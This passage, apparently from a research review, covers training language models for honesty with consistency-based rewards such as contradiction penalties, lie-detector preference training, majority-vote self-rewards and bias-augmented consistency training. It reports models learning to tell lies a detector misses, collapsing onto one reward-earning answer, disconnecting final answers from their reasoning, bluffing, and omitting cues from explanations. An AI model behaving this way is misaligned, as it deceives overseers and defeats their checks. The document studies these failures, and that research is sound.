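The effect of raising the penalty c depends on the difference between p and q. If the overseer flags falsehoods and honest answers equally often, raising c adds the same expected penalty to both. If it flags honest answers more often, as it might with the white-gilled mushrooms, raising c gives the model more incentive to state the falsehood.

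The last column matters because the model can also give vague answers. Suppose a vague answer is never flagged but earns 1 point less than an unflagged honest one. Vague answers then earn more than honest ones once honest answers lose more than 1 point on average, which happens when the penalty c exceeds 10. At p = 0.25, a penalty between 5 and 10 makes honest, specific answers the best choice. If p is below about 0.18, no penalty can do this.

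*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training when b is zero and the only reward comes from an unreliable checker. It studies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that draws several answers to one prompt and strengthens those that score above the group's average. In its analysis, the outcome depends on how often the checker rewards right answers minus how often it rewards wrong ones. If the reward is simply the absence of a flag, that difference is (1 − q) − (1 − p), or p − q. When it is positive, wrong answers disappear, however unreliable the checker, and the checker's errors mainly slow training down. When it is zero, training favors neither right nor wrong answers. When it is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, and its accuracy rose or fell with the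 sign of the difference, as the analysis predicted. They expect rewards based on majority voting among a model's own answers to be vulnerable to the same kinds of error.

The method also divides each score by the spread of scores within the group. If flags are the only reward, doubling the penalty changes almost nothing, even when p is well above q. The penalty's size matters only relative to other rewards, such as b.

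The result of Rad and colleagues is encouraging because even a poor overseer can suffice if it flags falsehoods more often than truths. But p, the chance that a falsehood is flagged, is an average over the falsehoods a model currently tells, and training changes which ones it tells. Suppose half of an agent's false reports are careless and always draw a flag, while the other half follow one coherent story and draw a flag 20% of the time. The average is 60%, which is high enough to make falsehood a losing strategy overall. The coherent reports still benefit the agent, because at p = 0.2 the two sides of the inequality are 0.8 and 0.4. Training would remove the careless reports and strengthen the coherent ones, and p would fall from 0.6 towards 0.2.

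### Training with a lie detector

The most similar large experiment used a lie detector instead of an overseer that compares answers. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) asked whether training with such a detector makes a model honest or teaches it to lie without triggering the detector. They built DolusChat, a set of about 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts given to an AI assistant, a user's question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

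The detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activity of the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 as the model processed a reply. Cundy and Gleave trained it on 5% of the conversations, with correct labels. They then simulated raters who like lies they don't notice. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1, so the raters had a 73% chance of preferring an undetected lie to the truth. They preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, according to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary by the research nonprofit FAR.AI. Cundy and Gleave's paper implies 95%, but its formula gives 88%.

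Cundy and Gleave used these preferences to train models in two ways. In the GRPO runs, a separate reward model learned the raters' preferences and scored replies that the model in training wrote. With direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned from the fixed pairs of replies without generating its own. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained models' replies were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

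| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Deceptive replies after training |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the deception rate jumped to over 85% once the detector missed more than about a quarter to a third of the lies. The detector used in training missed almost all of the resulting lies. With DPO, deception rose more smoothly as the detector became less sensitive. It stayed under 25% at the sensitivities that Cundy and Gleave considered realistic, and *Avoiding AI Deception* puts the maximum at 65%.

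The inequality helps show why the 93% is surprising. An undetected lie earned 1 point more than the truth and a detected one 2 points less. A truthful reply kept its reward even if the detector flagged it, because a careful reviewer checked every flag. So b = 1, c = 2 and q = 0, and lying at random should earn less than telling the truth whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. It caught 57% of the lies in the data, so the average lie there was worth 0.71 points less than the truth. The model came to lie nearly all the time because it learned to tell the kind of lie the detector missed.

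Cundy and Gleave think a sensitive detector worked mainly because it left too few undetected lies in the data for the reward model to learn what they had in common. That protection may weaken as training methods improve. When the reward model learned from exact point values instead of the raters' noisy choices, the detector had to catch more than about 75% of lies before training produced honest models, compared with about 60% for the ordinary reward model. They found no clear trend with size among models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

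#### The pull towards the original model

Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty, called KL regularization, for moving away from a reference copy of the model. In this experiment, the reference was a version of Llama briefly trained on the replies the raters had chosen. With a detector that caught about 68% of lies, strengthening the penalty from zero to its highest setting reduced deceptive replies from a peak of 95% to as little as 25%. With a detector that caught about 91%, the strength of the penalty made much less difference.

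When the penalty was very weak, the model's replies all came to follow one template, with a few details filled in from the conversation. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since the replies scored well but were unlike anything in the lie detector's training data.

The penalty favours honesty only if the reference model is fairly honest. It would do less to make a coding agent honest if earlier training had taught the agent to report every repair as a success. Cundy and Gleave also doubt that developers of the largest models could use such a strong penalty, since training for reasoning models has moved towards weaker ones.

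#### False alarms

In a preliminary variant, Cundy and Gleave dropped the careful reviewer, so truthful replies that set off the detector lost reward just as detected lies did. This is closer to a contradiction penalty, which acts on the overseer's flag directly. More sensitive detectors again produced more honest models, until sensitivity reached about 90%. Between there and 100%, the detector also flagged many truthful replies, and deception rose. Cundy and Gleave suggest that false alarms gave the reward model extra information about what the detector reacts to. False alarms also raise q, which makes honesty less rewarding. For both reasons, an overseer told to flag anything suspicious might do worse than a more selective one.

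#### How a lie detector differs from a contradiction flag

The detector learned from replies labelled as lies, so it responded to features of lying. A model that tells the same lie in every context might still set it off, but a sound contradiction check would not flag that model. In this respect, the experiment was more favorable to honesty than training with a contradiction penalty would be.

Other differences favour the penalty. The detector judged each reply alone, while an overseer can compare many answers and ask new questions, so a false story has to stay consistent across more answers. The simulated raters were also designed to prefer undetected lies, whereas under a contradiction penalty lying is rewarded only if the task score rewards it. Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activity, so the trained model could escape it only by changing its words, as it would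 with a contradiction penalty.

For these reasons, the roughly 70% at which their models turned dishonest can't be taken as a threshold for contradiction flags. But with contradiction flags too, the average detection rate can suggest that honesty earns more reward while training steers the model toward falsehoods that the detector seldom catches.

### Rewards for avoiding contradictions

Some experiments have used contradictions found by a language model as a training reward, though most looked for contradictions with an outside text. In the closest experiment, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues gave a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between an answer and documents retrieved from the web, and 0 if it found any. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the verifier.

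In the larger model, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong short answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Much of this came from the model saying less. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. On PopQA, a test of factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. About 18% of all its responses were therefore correct, somewhat fewer than before. When made to guess, it was right about as often as the original model, so the training had changed which answers it gave when allowed to decline, while leaving its knowledge intact.

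Abstention can therefore reduce the number of contradictions in a useful way, because most of the claims the model dropped were false. A model that stops presenting guesses as facts may well have become more honest, but Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare the answers with the model's beliefs. The model also earned the reward in less useful ways. With a weaker pull towards the original model, its answers became too short to be informative. When Chen and colleagues instead rewarded the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model added true statements that were less relevant to the question.

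This reward checks answers against web documents, which ties it to the facts in a way that comparing a model's own answers with each other does not. If an answer contradicts a reliable document, it is probably wrong, however consistently the model repeats it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly uses a verifier to compare each claim with a checklist of facts. It adds a reward model that judges whether claims are true within the limits of what the trained model knows. That comes nearer to honesty, but this reward model was again tested on how accurately it classified claims.

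The role-playing study by Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded agreement without checking outside facts. It used a language-model judge, and the main reward was for lines that agreed with the assigned character. Consistency with the character rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% for simulated students and 37.6% for simulated patients. They warn that such a reward may penalize justified changes of mind, which real people have. It could also penalize an honest model that changes its answer after learning something new during a conversation.

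Liao and colleagues rewarded a judge model when its verdict on a whole set of rules matched the verdict implied by its separate judgments of each rule. Disagreement fell from 70.9% of cases to 37.5%. The model might have earned this reward by changing the separate judgments instead, so they added a penalty to hold those in place. It worked, since training changed 36.4% of the overall verdicts and only 3.7% of the separate ones. Without such a safeguard, training could change either of two conflicting answers to make them agree.

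Rewarding agreement may do little when the model is already rewarded for correct answers. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) combined a reward for correct answers with a bonus for agreement across different presentations of a logic problem. The bonus's effect was no larger than the difference between two runs with different random seeds, which was 1.3 to 2.8 percentage points.

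*Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It trained a model that looks up documents before answering, and rewarded it only for giving similar answers to reworded versions of the same question. A language-model judge rated 59% of its answers correct, compared with 52% for a model rewarded for matching reference answers word for word. However, it scored lower on word overlap with the reference answers, at 23.5% compared with 37.4%. The judge's ratings may be the fairer test, since a right answer can use different words. The model also had documents to consult, so reading them more carefully was one way to become consistent.

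None of these experiments measured honesty. No published study appears to have penalized a model for contradictions an AI overseer found in its answers and then tested whether those answers matched what the model believed.

### Bluffing and admitting ignorance

A contradiction penalty also affects what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Under an ordinary reward for accuracy, a right answer might earn 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −k. A model that is right with probability a should guess when a > k(1 − a), or equivalently when k < a/(1 − a).

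In one setting of *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule on a small model that answered 70.1% of school mathematics problems correctly and had a break-even penalty of about 2.3. A run with a penalty of around 3 kept answering, while two runs with a penalty of around 9 ended with the model claiming ignorance on almost every problem. In this setting the collapse was dishonest in an unusual way, since the model said it didn't know answers it could have given. *TruthRL* found the same tension when it varied the reward for abstaining. Penalizing "I don't know" produced more false answers, and rewarding it produced too many abstentions.

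Contradiction flags change this calculation because they don't penalize a wrong guess that the model repeats consistently. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If right answers gained a point and wrong answers lost one, guessing would score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and the model would do better to admit ignorance. But if raters can't check the answer and give a point for any specific reply, a model that repeats one guess in every context gets the full point and avoids the contradiction penalty. The penalty discourages changing the guess, so it may teach a model to sound sure of answers it is unsure about.

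Rewarding true answers to some questions can also encourage bluffing on others. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code-checking task, "correct" was the right answer for a program without bugs and a bluff for a program with one. Rewarding the model for saying "correct" about good programs made it say so more often about buggy ones too. By their estimate, an honest attempt at finding a bug had to earn about 2.1 times as much reward as a bluff, on average, for honesty to increase from the start. In runs where it earned 1.25 times as much, honest verdicts first fell nearly to zero and were still recovering when training ended. Similarly, a coding agent whose repairs usually succeed would earn most of its reward for saying "fixed" truthfully, and it could learn to say the same when a repair failed.

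Raising the reward for finding bugs helped only up to a point. When an honest attempt earned twice as much as a bluff, the two code models still recognized 79% and 78% of correct programs after 100 steps of training, about as many as before. When it earned three times as much, they recognized only 45% and 52%. An overseer that rewarded a model for admitting faults could likewise lead it to report faults that aren't there.

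The race in Bottman and Oblomkov's title is between a model's improving skill and its growing habit of bluffing. A contradiction penalty could set off a different race, between the model giving up careless falsehoods and finding a coherent false story that earns more reward than the truth. At first, honesty would earn more, because most of the model's falsehoods would be careless and draw many flags. Cundy and Gleave's results suggest that the model is more likely to find such a story first if it tries out many answers of its own, and less likely if it is strongly penalized for moving away from an honest starting point.

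## Rewarding agreement among a model's own answers

Researchers have already trained many models to agree with themselves on questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics. The reward is simpler than a contradiction penalty because it needs no overseer, but it encourages much the same behavior. The researchers used the correct answers only to score the results, so these experiments show how often the answer a model settled on was correct.

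### How majority reward works

The model answers one question many times, with some randomness so its answers can differ. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and treats the most common one as if it were correct. Each attempt that gave this answer gets a reward of 1, and every other attempt gets 0. Reinforcement learning makes the rewarded attempts more likely, and the process repeats with the updated model. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 64 attempts per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

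Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer in 50% of its attempts, the right answer in 30% and other answers in the remaining 20%. In a vote among 64 attempts, the wrong answer beats the right one about 97% of the time. If each round of training doubles the odds of the winning answer against all the rest, and the wrong answer keeps winning, the model changes as follows.

| Round | Leading wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
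|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 20% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.06% | 0.04% |

The right answer becomes less likely at the same rate as the other losing answers, because the vote gives all of them a reward of 0. If the right answer had started at 50% and the wrong one at 30%, the right answer would have risen to 99.9% by the same calculation.

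A contradiction penalty would have a similar effect here. If the model answers five wordings of the question with these frequencies, the common wrong answer contradicts two of the other four answers on average, while the right answer contradicts 2.8. The overseer would therefore flag the right answer more often, because it is less common.

Average accuracy can rise even while training removes right answers. Suppose that on half the questions in a test, a model gives the right answer in 50% of its attempts and one wrong answer in 30%, and that these shares are reversed on the other half. Rewarding agreement moves the model towards its most common answer to each question, so accuracy rises from 40% to nearly 50%. But before training, 32 attempts at each question would almost certainly have included a right answer to every question, and afterwards they include one for only about half.

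### Why the leading answer takes over

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) stated this pattern as a theorem in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*. Under majority reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

The idea of the proof is that y* wins the vote as long as the attempts reflect the model's probabilities, so the average reward equals π(y*|x). Training raises the average reward, which it can do only by raising this probability. That keeps y* in the lead, so it wins the vote again, and the probability approaches 1.

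Real votes are noisier. With only eight attempts, the right answer in the example would beat the leading wrong one about 26% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling error from the bias that remains however many attempts the model makes. The paper's method reduces the harm from sampling error by making more cautious updates after unreliable votes. It matched or beat the strongest earlier method of this kind in 24 of 30 comparisons. It isn't meant to correct the bias, because developers generally can't identify that without outside information.

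Zhang and colleagues propose looking at how the model reaches each answer instead of counting votes. Their method, CoVo, divides a solution into steps. After each step, it measures how likely the model finds each of the final answers that appeared in any attempt. A solution has high "consistency" if its own final answer is the likeliest after most steps, and low "volatility" if the last step after which another answer was likelier came early. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the solution's own answer was the likeliest after 82% of steps on average for correct solutions and 24% for incorrect ones.

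CoVo averages these measures over all the solutions that reach the same answer, so being common doesn't by itself raise an answer's reward. It also adds a bonus for unusual steps to keep the model exploring. In the 50/30/20 example, the right answer could get the higher reward if the model reached it steadily and wavered on the way to the wrong one.

The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

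| Model | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Majority reward | CoVo | GRPO with correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 48.2% | 51.0% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 65.4% | 67.8% | 68.2% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 77.2% | 78.2% | 78.4% | 78.2% |

CoVo did about as well as training with the correct answers, but so did majority voting, and the two methods differed by only one or two problems out of 500. The stronger argument for CoVo is that its rewards stayed accurate throughout training, while those from majority voting became less reliable. But CoVo's rewards still depend on the model's own probabilities, so a model with a firm misconception might move toward the wrong answer from the first step and earn a high reward.

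### Early gains

Zuo and colleagues trained models on a test's questions without the answers, then scored them on the same questions. The tests were AIME 2024 and AMC, which are math competitions, MATH-500, which is also in mathematics, and GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
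|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The only decline in the table came on GPQA, where the model started at 29.1%. Guessing among the four choices would score about 25%, so the model had little knowledge for the vote to amplify.

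The gains on AIME are harder to explain, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B's initial vote was right on only 37% of the questions. But Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up only 16.6% of its attempts. Most wrong attempts therefore didn't match the vote and earned 0, as they would have with a real answer key, an effect Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

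Lucky hits can't explain the whole gain. When the vote is wrong, the winning answer gets a reward of 1 and all other answers, including the right one, get 0, so training on that question alone doesn't teach the model to prefer the right answer. Yet on AMC, a smaller model's average accuracy rose more than 20 points above the accuracy of its own initial vote. The leading answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions, which can't happen in the 50/30/20 example.

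That example treats each question separately, but a model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on questions where the vote is right can improve the methods it uses on others. Zuo and colleagues found that training on one test also raised scores on tests the model had not trained on.

Part of the gain may have come from the smaller model learning to give shorter answers, rather than from better mathematics. On the easiest problems in MATH-500, it was right 25.9% of the time before training, worse than its 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624, and accuracy reached 71.2%. The model may already have been able to solve many of these problems but kept writing past the point where it should have given an answer. On the hardest problems,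 accuracy rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

### Collapse into one answer

Longer training can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, then tested it on competition problems it had not seen. At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. With two of the collections, MATH and past AIME problems, its peak accuracy matched that of models trained on the correct answers.

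The third collection, DAPO, contains 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers, then fell sharply as the reward shot up. The model had begun to produce nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. The same thing happened with MATH when training made more than two passes through it.

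In the 50/30/20 example, the model settles on a separate answer to each question, and some of those answers are right. A model that gives the same answer to every question also earns full reward, without reading the questions. Shafayat and colleagues note that this policy is optimal under majority reward, and they suspect that models adopt it sooner when the problems are hard, because solving them takes more work than giving up.

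*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example that bears directly on honesty. It examined a model with 3 billion parameters after 846 steps of majority reward on science questions. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose in its reasoning but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to an unrelated problem about a spinning wheel, after solving it correctly. All its attempts agreed, so the reward was 1. Training had made the model's final answers consistent by disconnecting them from its reasoning.

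An overseer might catch this where a vote can't. If it read the reasoning, it could flag the contradiction between 68.4 and 0. It could also ask for the total mass of the solution, which can't be 0 because the solution contains 100 grams of water. But Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed models wrote almost random text before their answers, which would have left an overseer little to compare.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three ways to avoid the collapse. First, they tested the model on 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, for which they had answers, so that they could stop training near the peak. Second, they took all the votes from the original model before training began. Repeating a single answer then earned little reward, because the targets no longer moved to match it, and training remained stable with similar accuracy. Finally, they kept only the easiest third of the problems. This delayed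 the collapse, even when they chose the problems by how consistent the original model's answers were, which requires no answer key.

Fixed votes prevent the model from creating an easier target, but they preserve every mistake in the original vote. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a 2026 survey, describes several later safeguards. One adds agreement across related questions and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a guide. Another intervenes when right answers start to disappear from the votes. According to the survey, such measures reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

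### Keeping minority answers alive

One way to slow the takeover is to give unusual answers a bonus. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how large the bonus has to be. Suppose seven of eight attempts give the leading answer and one gives another. Their bonus is c times −log(share), where "share" is the fraction of attempts that gave the answer. The lone answer's bonus exceeds the leader's by

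c × [log(7/8) − log(1/8)] = c log 7

The leading answer gets 1 more from the vote, so the lone answer scores higher only if c is greater than 1/log 7, or about 0.514.

They tested this on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half. Under majority reward alone, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps, meaning that at least 95% of the attempts agreed. With a bonus of c = 0.6, fewer than 2% had. A bonus of the same size failed when they added it after GRPO divides the rewards by their spread, because it then had to be two to three times larger to work.

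Without the bonus, training raised the accuracy of a single attempt from 35.4% to 48.1%. This is close to the 50% expected if the model always gave the answer it had given most often before training. At least one of 32 attempts was right on 56.1% of the problems. With the bonus, this rose to 71.0%, but the accuracy of a single attempt was only 36.5%, about the same as before training.

The surviving right answers are useful only if something can pick them out. Hwang and Hwang had a separate model score the reasoning in 32 attempts at each problem and choose the best. It chose a right answer for 52.6% of the problems after training with majority reward, 56.9% when training included the bonus, and 60.3% with no training. With such a scoring model available, skipping the training would have given better results.

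Hwang and Hwang also proved, for a model of training on a single question, that a bonus of this kind never changes how the answers rank in popularity. The bonus can keep a right answer from disappearing but can't move it past a more popular wrong one, because it treats all answers alike. Correcting a wrong majority requires something that distinguishes true from false answers, such as a verifier. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an outside tool to check answers, so that a popular false answer can lose its lead.

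### Searching for labels that fit together

Majority reward compares answers to the same question. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, by contrast, looks for labels that make sense together across a whole set of questions. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives each item a label such as "true" or "false". It searches for the labels with the highest score

U = αP − I

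where I counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other, α is a weight, and P measures mutual predictability. To calculate P, the algorithm hides each label in turn, asks the pretrained model how likely that label is given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of those probabilities. If the model can guess each of four labels with 90% confidence from the other three, P is about −0.42. If it can only guess at random, P is about −2.77. Labels that follow one idea the model understands therefore score higher than a random mixture.

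Labeling everything true would also make the labels easy to predict. The term I prevents this by applying simple rules, such as that two different answers to one mathematics problem can't both be right. This rule also helps tell true labels from reversed ones, which Contrast-Consistent Search could not do. If a problem has one right answer and two different wrong ones, reversing the labels would mark two incompatible answers as true.

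The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an item, gives it the label that best fits the others and repairs any contradictions by choosing the consistent combination with the highest score. The algorithm keeps the result if it raises the score U, and may keep it even if it lowers U, with a probability of exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in U and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. A result that lowers U by 1 point has a 37% chance of being kept when T is 1, and almost none when T is 0.1. Accepting some worse results early on helps the search move past labels that fit together but could be improved.

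The pretrained model doesn't change during the search, so it can't make the labels more predictable by becoming simpler. The researchers train it on the finished labels only after the search ends.

With Llama 3 models, ICM did as well as training on correct labels at checking solutions to school mathematics problems and at judging answers to TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. It beat training on human raters' labels at choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. ICM depended on a capable model, since on TruthfulQA it fell somewhat short of training on correct labels when used with the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

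Another test was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. Five people labelled the examples with perfect consistency but were right only about 60% of the time. ICM reached 80%, the same as training on correct labels. It did better than the people because the pretrained model had learned more than they had about how men and women write.

The researchers also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies and train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored about the same as an assistant trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another model judged the replies, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant said what it believed.

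### When the labels follow the wrong idea

ICM can find only ideas that already come naturally to the model. To show this, its developers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better without telling it about the preference, and ICM's labels matched the preference no more often than chance. Labeling poems by whether they mention the sun is coherent, but the model judged poems by other criteria.

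In that test the desired idea was obscure. A more prominent competing idea can do just as much harm, as political leaning did in the experiments of Canavan and colleagues. Instead of ICM itself, they used a related relabelling method that needs less compute, and earlier work had found its labels about as accurate as ICM's.

They also gave the methods pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and altered one at random. In some runs, the prompt said a character agreed with the altered solution. In others, the altered solution had extra punctuation or a different tense. None of these changes was related to correctness, but the more prominent ones distracted the methods from it, especially the character's agreement.

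Unequal numbers of true and false examples also caused trouble. Developers looking for malicious computer commands, for instance, would probably have a collection of mostly safe ones. Combining several methods, or adding a few easy questions with known answers, only partly helped.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* notes that methods like ICM use no labels of their own but count as partly supervised when pretraining is included. Their information about what is true comes from the text the model learned from.

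### Forecasts that agree but don't improve

Forecasting gives a cleaner test of whether consistency improves accuracy. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the approach of Fluri and colleagues to ten checks. If a model gives both major American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor could bet against both forecasts and profit whoever wins. That guaranteed profit measures the inconsistency. The researchers compared this measure with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

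Before anyone tried to make the forecasters more consistent, their consistency was a useful sign of their accuracy. Across the forecasters tested, the correlation between inconsistency and error was 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions built from news articles, partly because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

Individual checks varied widely in their correlation with error. The conditional probability check had a correlation of 0.92 on the website questions. It requires that the chance of one event, multiplied by the chance of a second event given the first, equal the chance of both. The check that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% had a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, so more consistent models were, if anything, slightly worse.

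A forecaster that answers 50% to everything helps explain the difference. It passes the check on opposites, since 50% and 50% add to 100%, but it fails the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25% and it would answer 50%. On the news questions, the three checks that this forecaster fails also had the strongest correlations, from 0.63 to 0.75. Checks appear to be more informative when a forecaster can't pass them by always answering 50%.

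Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions. It collects GPT-4o mini's forecasts on several related questions and replaces them with the consistent set that a bettor would use against them. If the model gives 50% for one wording of a question and 60% for another, both move to about 55%. The researchers repeated this correction up to four times. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used in the correction, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

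Little changed because reconciling two forecasts of the same event removes only the noise between them, not any error they share. When both forecasts move to their midpoint, their average squared error falls by the square of half the gap between them. For forecasts of 50% and 60%, the reduction is 0.05², or 0.0025, whether or not the event happens. Always saying 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a hundred times that reduction.

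This correction involved no training. Paleka and colleagues expect that passing many different checks at once would be hard without a consistent picture of the world. But they warn that a model trained to be consistent could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting better. They suggest having an adversary choose the checks the model is most likely to fail.

### When agreement helped

Rewarding agreement improved accuracy when the model's most common answer was already right on enough questions. Some of the improvement then spread to questions where that answer was wrong. ICM had a similar requirement, since correctness had to be the idea that, for the model, best organized the labels.

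You can't tell from the training whether this condition holds. In the 50/30/20 example, the votes, the rewards and the final 99.9% would be the same if the leading answer were right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the right answer is less likely to be the most common one on complex problems, where the majority may reflect a systematic bias.

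The success with the easiest third of DAPO suggests that, on mathematics problems, strong agreement before training was a fairly good guide to correctness. Wrong answers to a calculation tend to differ from one another. But a popular misconception would recur across answers, as would an account of its own work that a model has learned to give because people like it. Developers could check a sample of answers to see whether agreement indicates correctness, but only on questions that somebody knows how to verify.

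## Training a model to answer alike under different prompts

An honest model gives the same answer to a factual question whatever answer the user seems to want. Two methods train for this directly. Each adds something to a neutral prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, then trains the model to respond as it did to the neutral version. The trainers decide beforehand to keep the neutral answer and change the other one. By contrast, a contradiction penalty doesn't determine which of two conflicting answers will change, and majority reward favours the more common one.

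Using the model's neutral answer as the training target brings the training closer to honesty, because a model's answer without pressure is one of the better signs of what it believes. It also means that any fault in the neutral answer will spread to the model's answers under other prompts.

### Copying the answer to a neutral prompt

*Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) addresses a known fault in language models. When a prompt hints at an answer, a model will often adopt it and give supporting reasoning that doesn't mention the hint. GPT-3.5, for example, gave two opposing arguments about oil spills, either of which might satisfy someone who read it alone. It first chose option A, reasoning that spills usually reduce the nutrients available to plants. When the prompt hinted at B, it argued that oil can break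 down and add nutrients.

Their remedy, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), has three steps. The model answers the clean prompt, which contains only the question, and the trainers save the whole response, including the reasoning. They then add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. Finally, they train the model to give the saved response to the altered prompt. If x′ is the altered prompt and y is the saved response, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimizes

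L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens. The loss is low when the model, having read the cue, still finds its earlier response likely. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the response is true. The trainers choose the suggested option at random, so the cue is sometimes right, because they want the model's reasoning to be unrelated to the cue rather than opposed to it.

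Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, each with a cue in which the user suggests an answer, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. They measured how much more often the model gave a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. On new tasks, this increase fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% for a control trained on the model's responses to prompts without cues. For eight kinds of bias that the training had not covered, the average fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. The training had little effect when the prompt contained a flawed argument for the wrong answer (67% to 59%) and almost none on the model's sensitivity to the order of the options (51% to 49%).

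BCT also reduced biased reasoning that is logically valid and supports the model's answer, which is the hardest kind to catch. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the share of responses containing such reasoning fell from 27.2% before training to 15.1% after.

BCT also trains the model to leave the cue out of its explanations, because a response to a clean prompt can't mention a cue that wasn't there. This is a drawback for honesty, since a model that still follows a cue should say so. When Chua and colleagues checked by hand, the original model had mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of the answers that followed it, and the trained model in none, which is a small change. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) offers an alternative that matches only how often the model gives an answer, not the whole response.

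### Matching the model's internal activity

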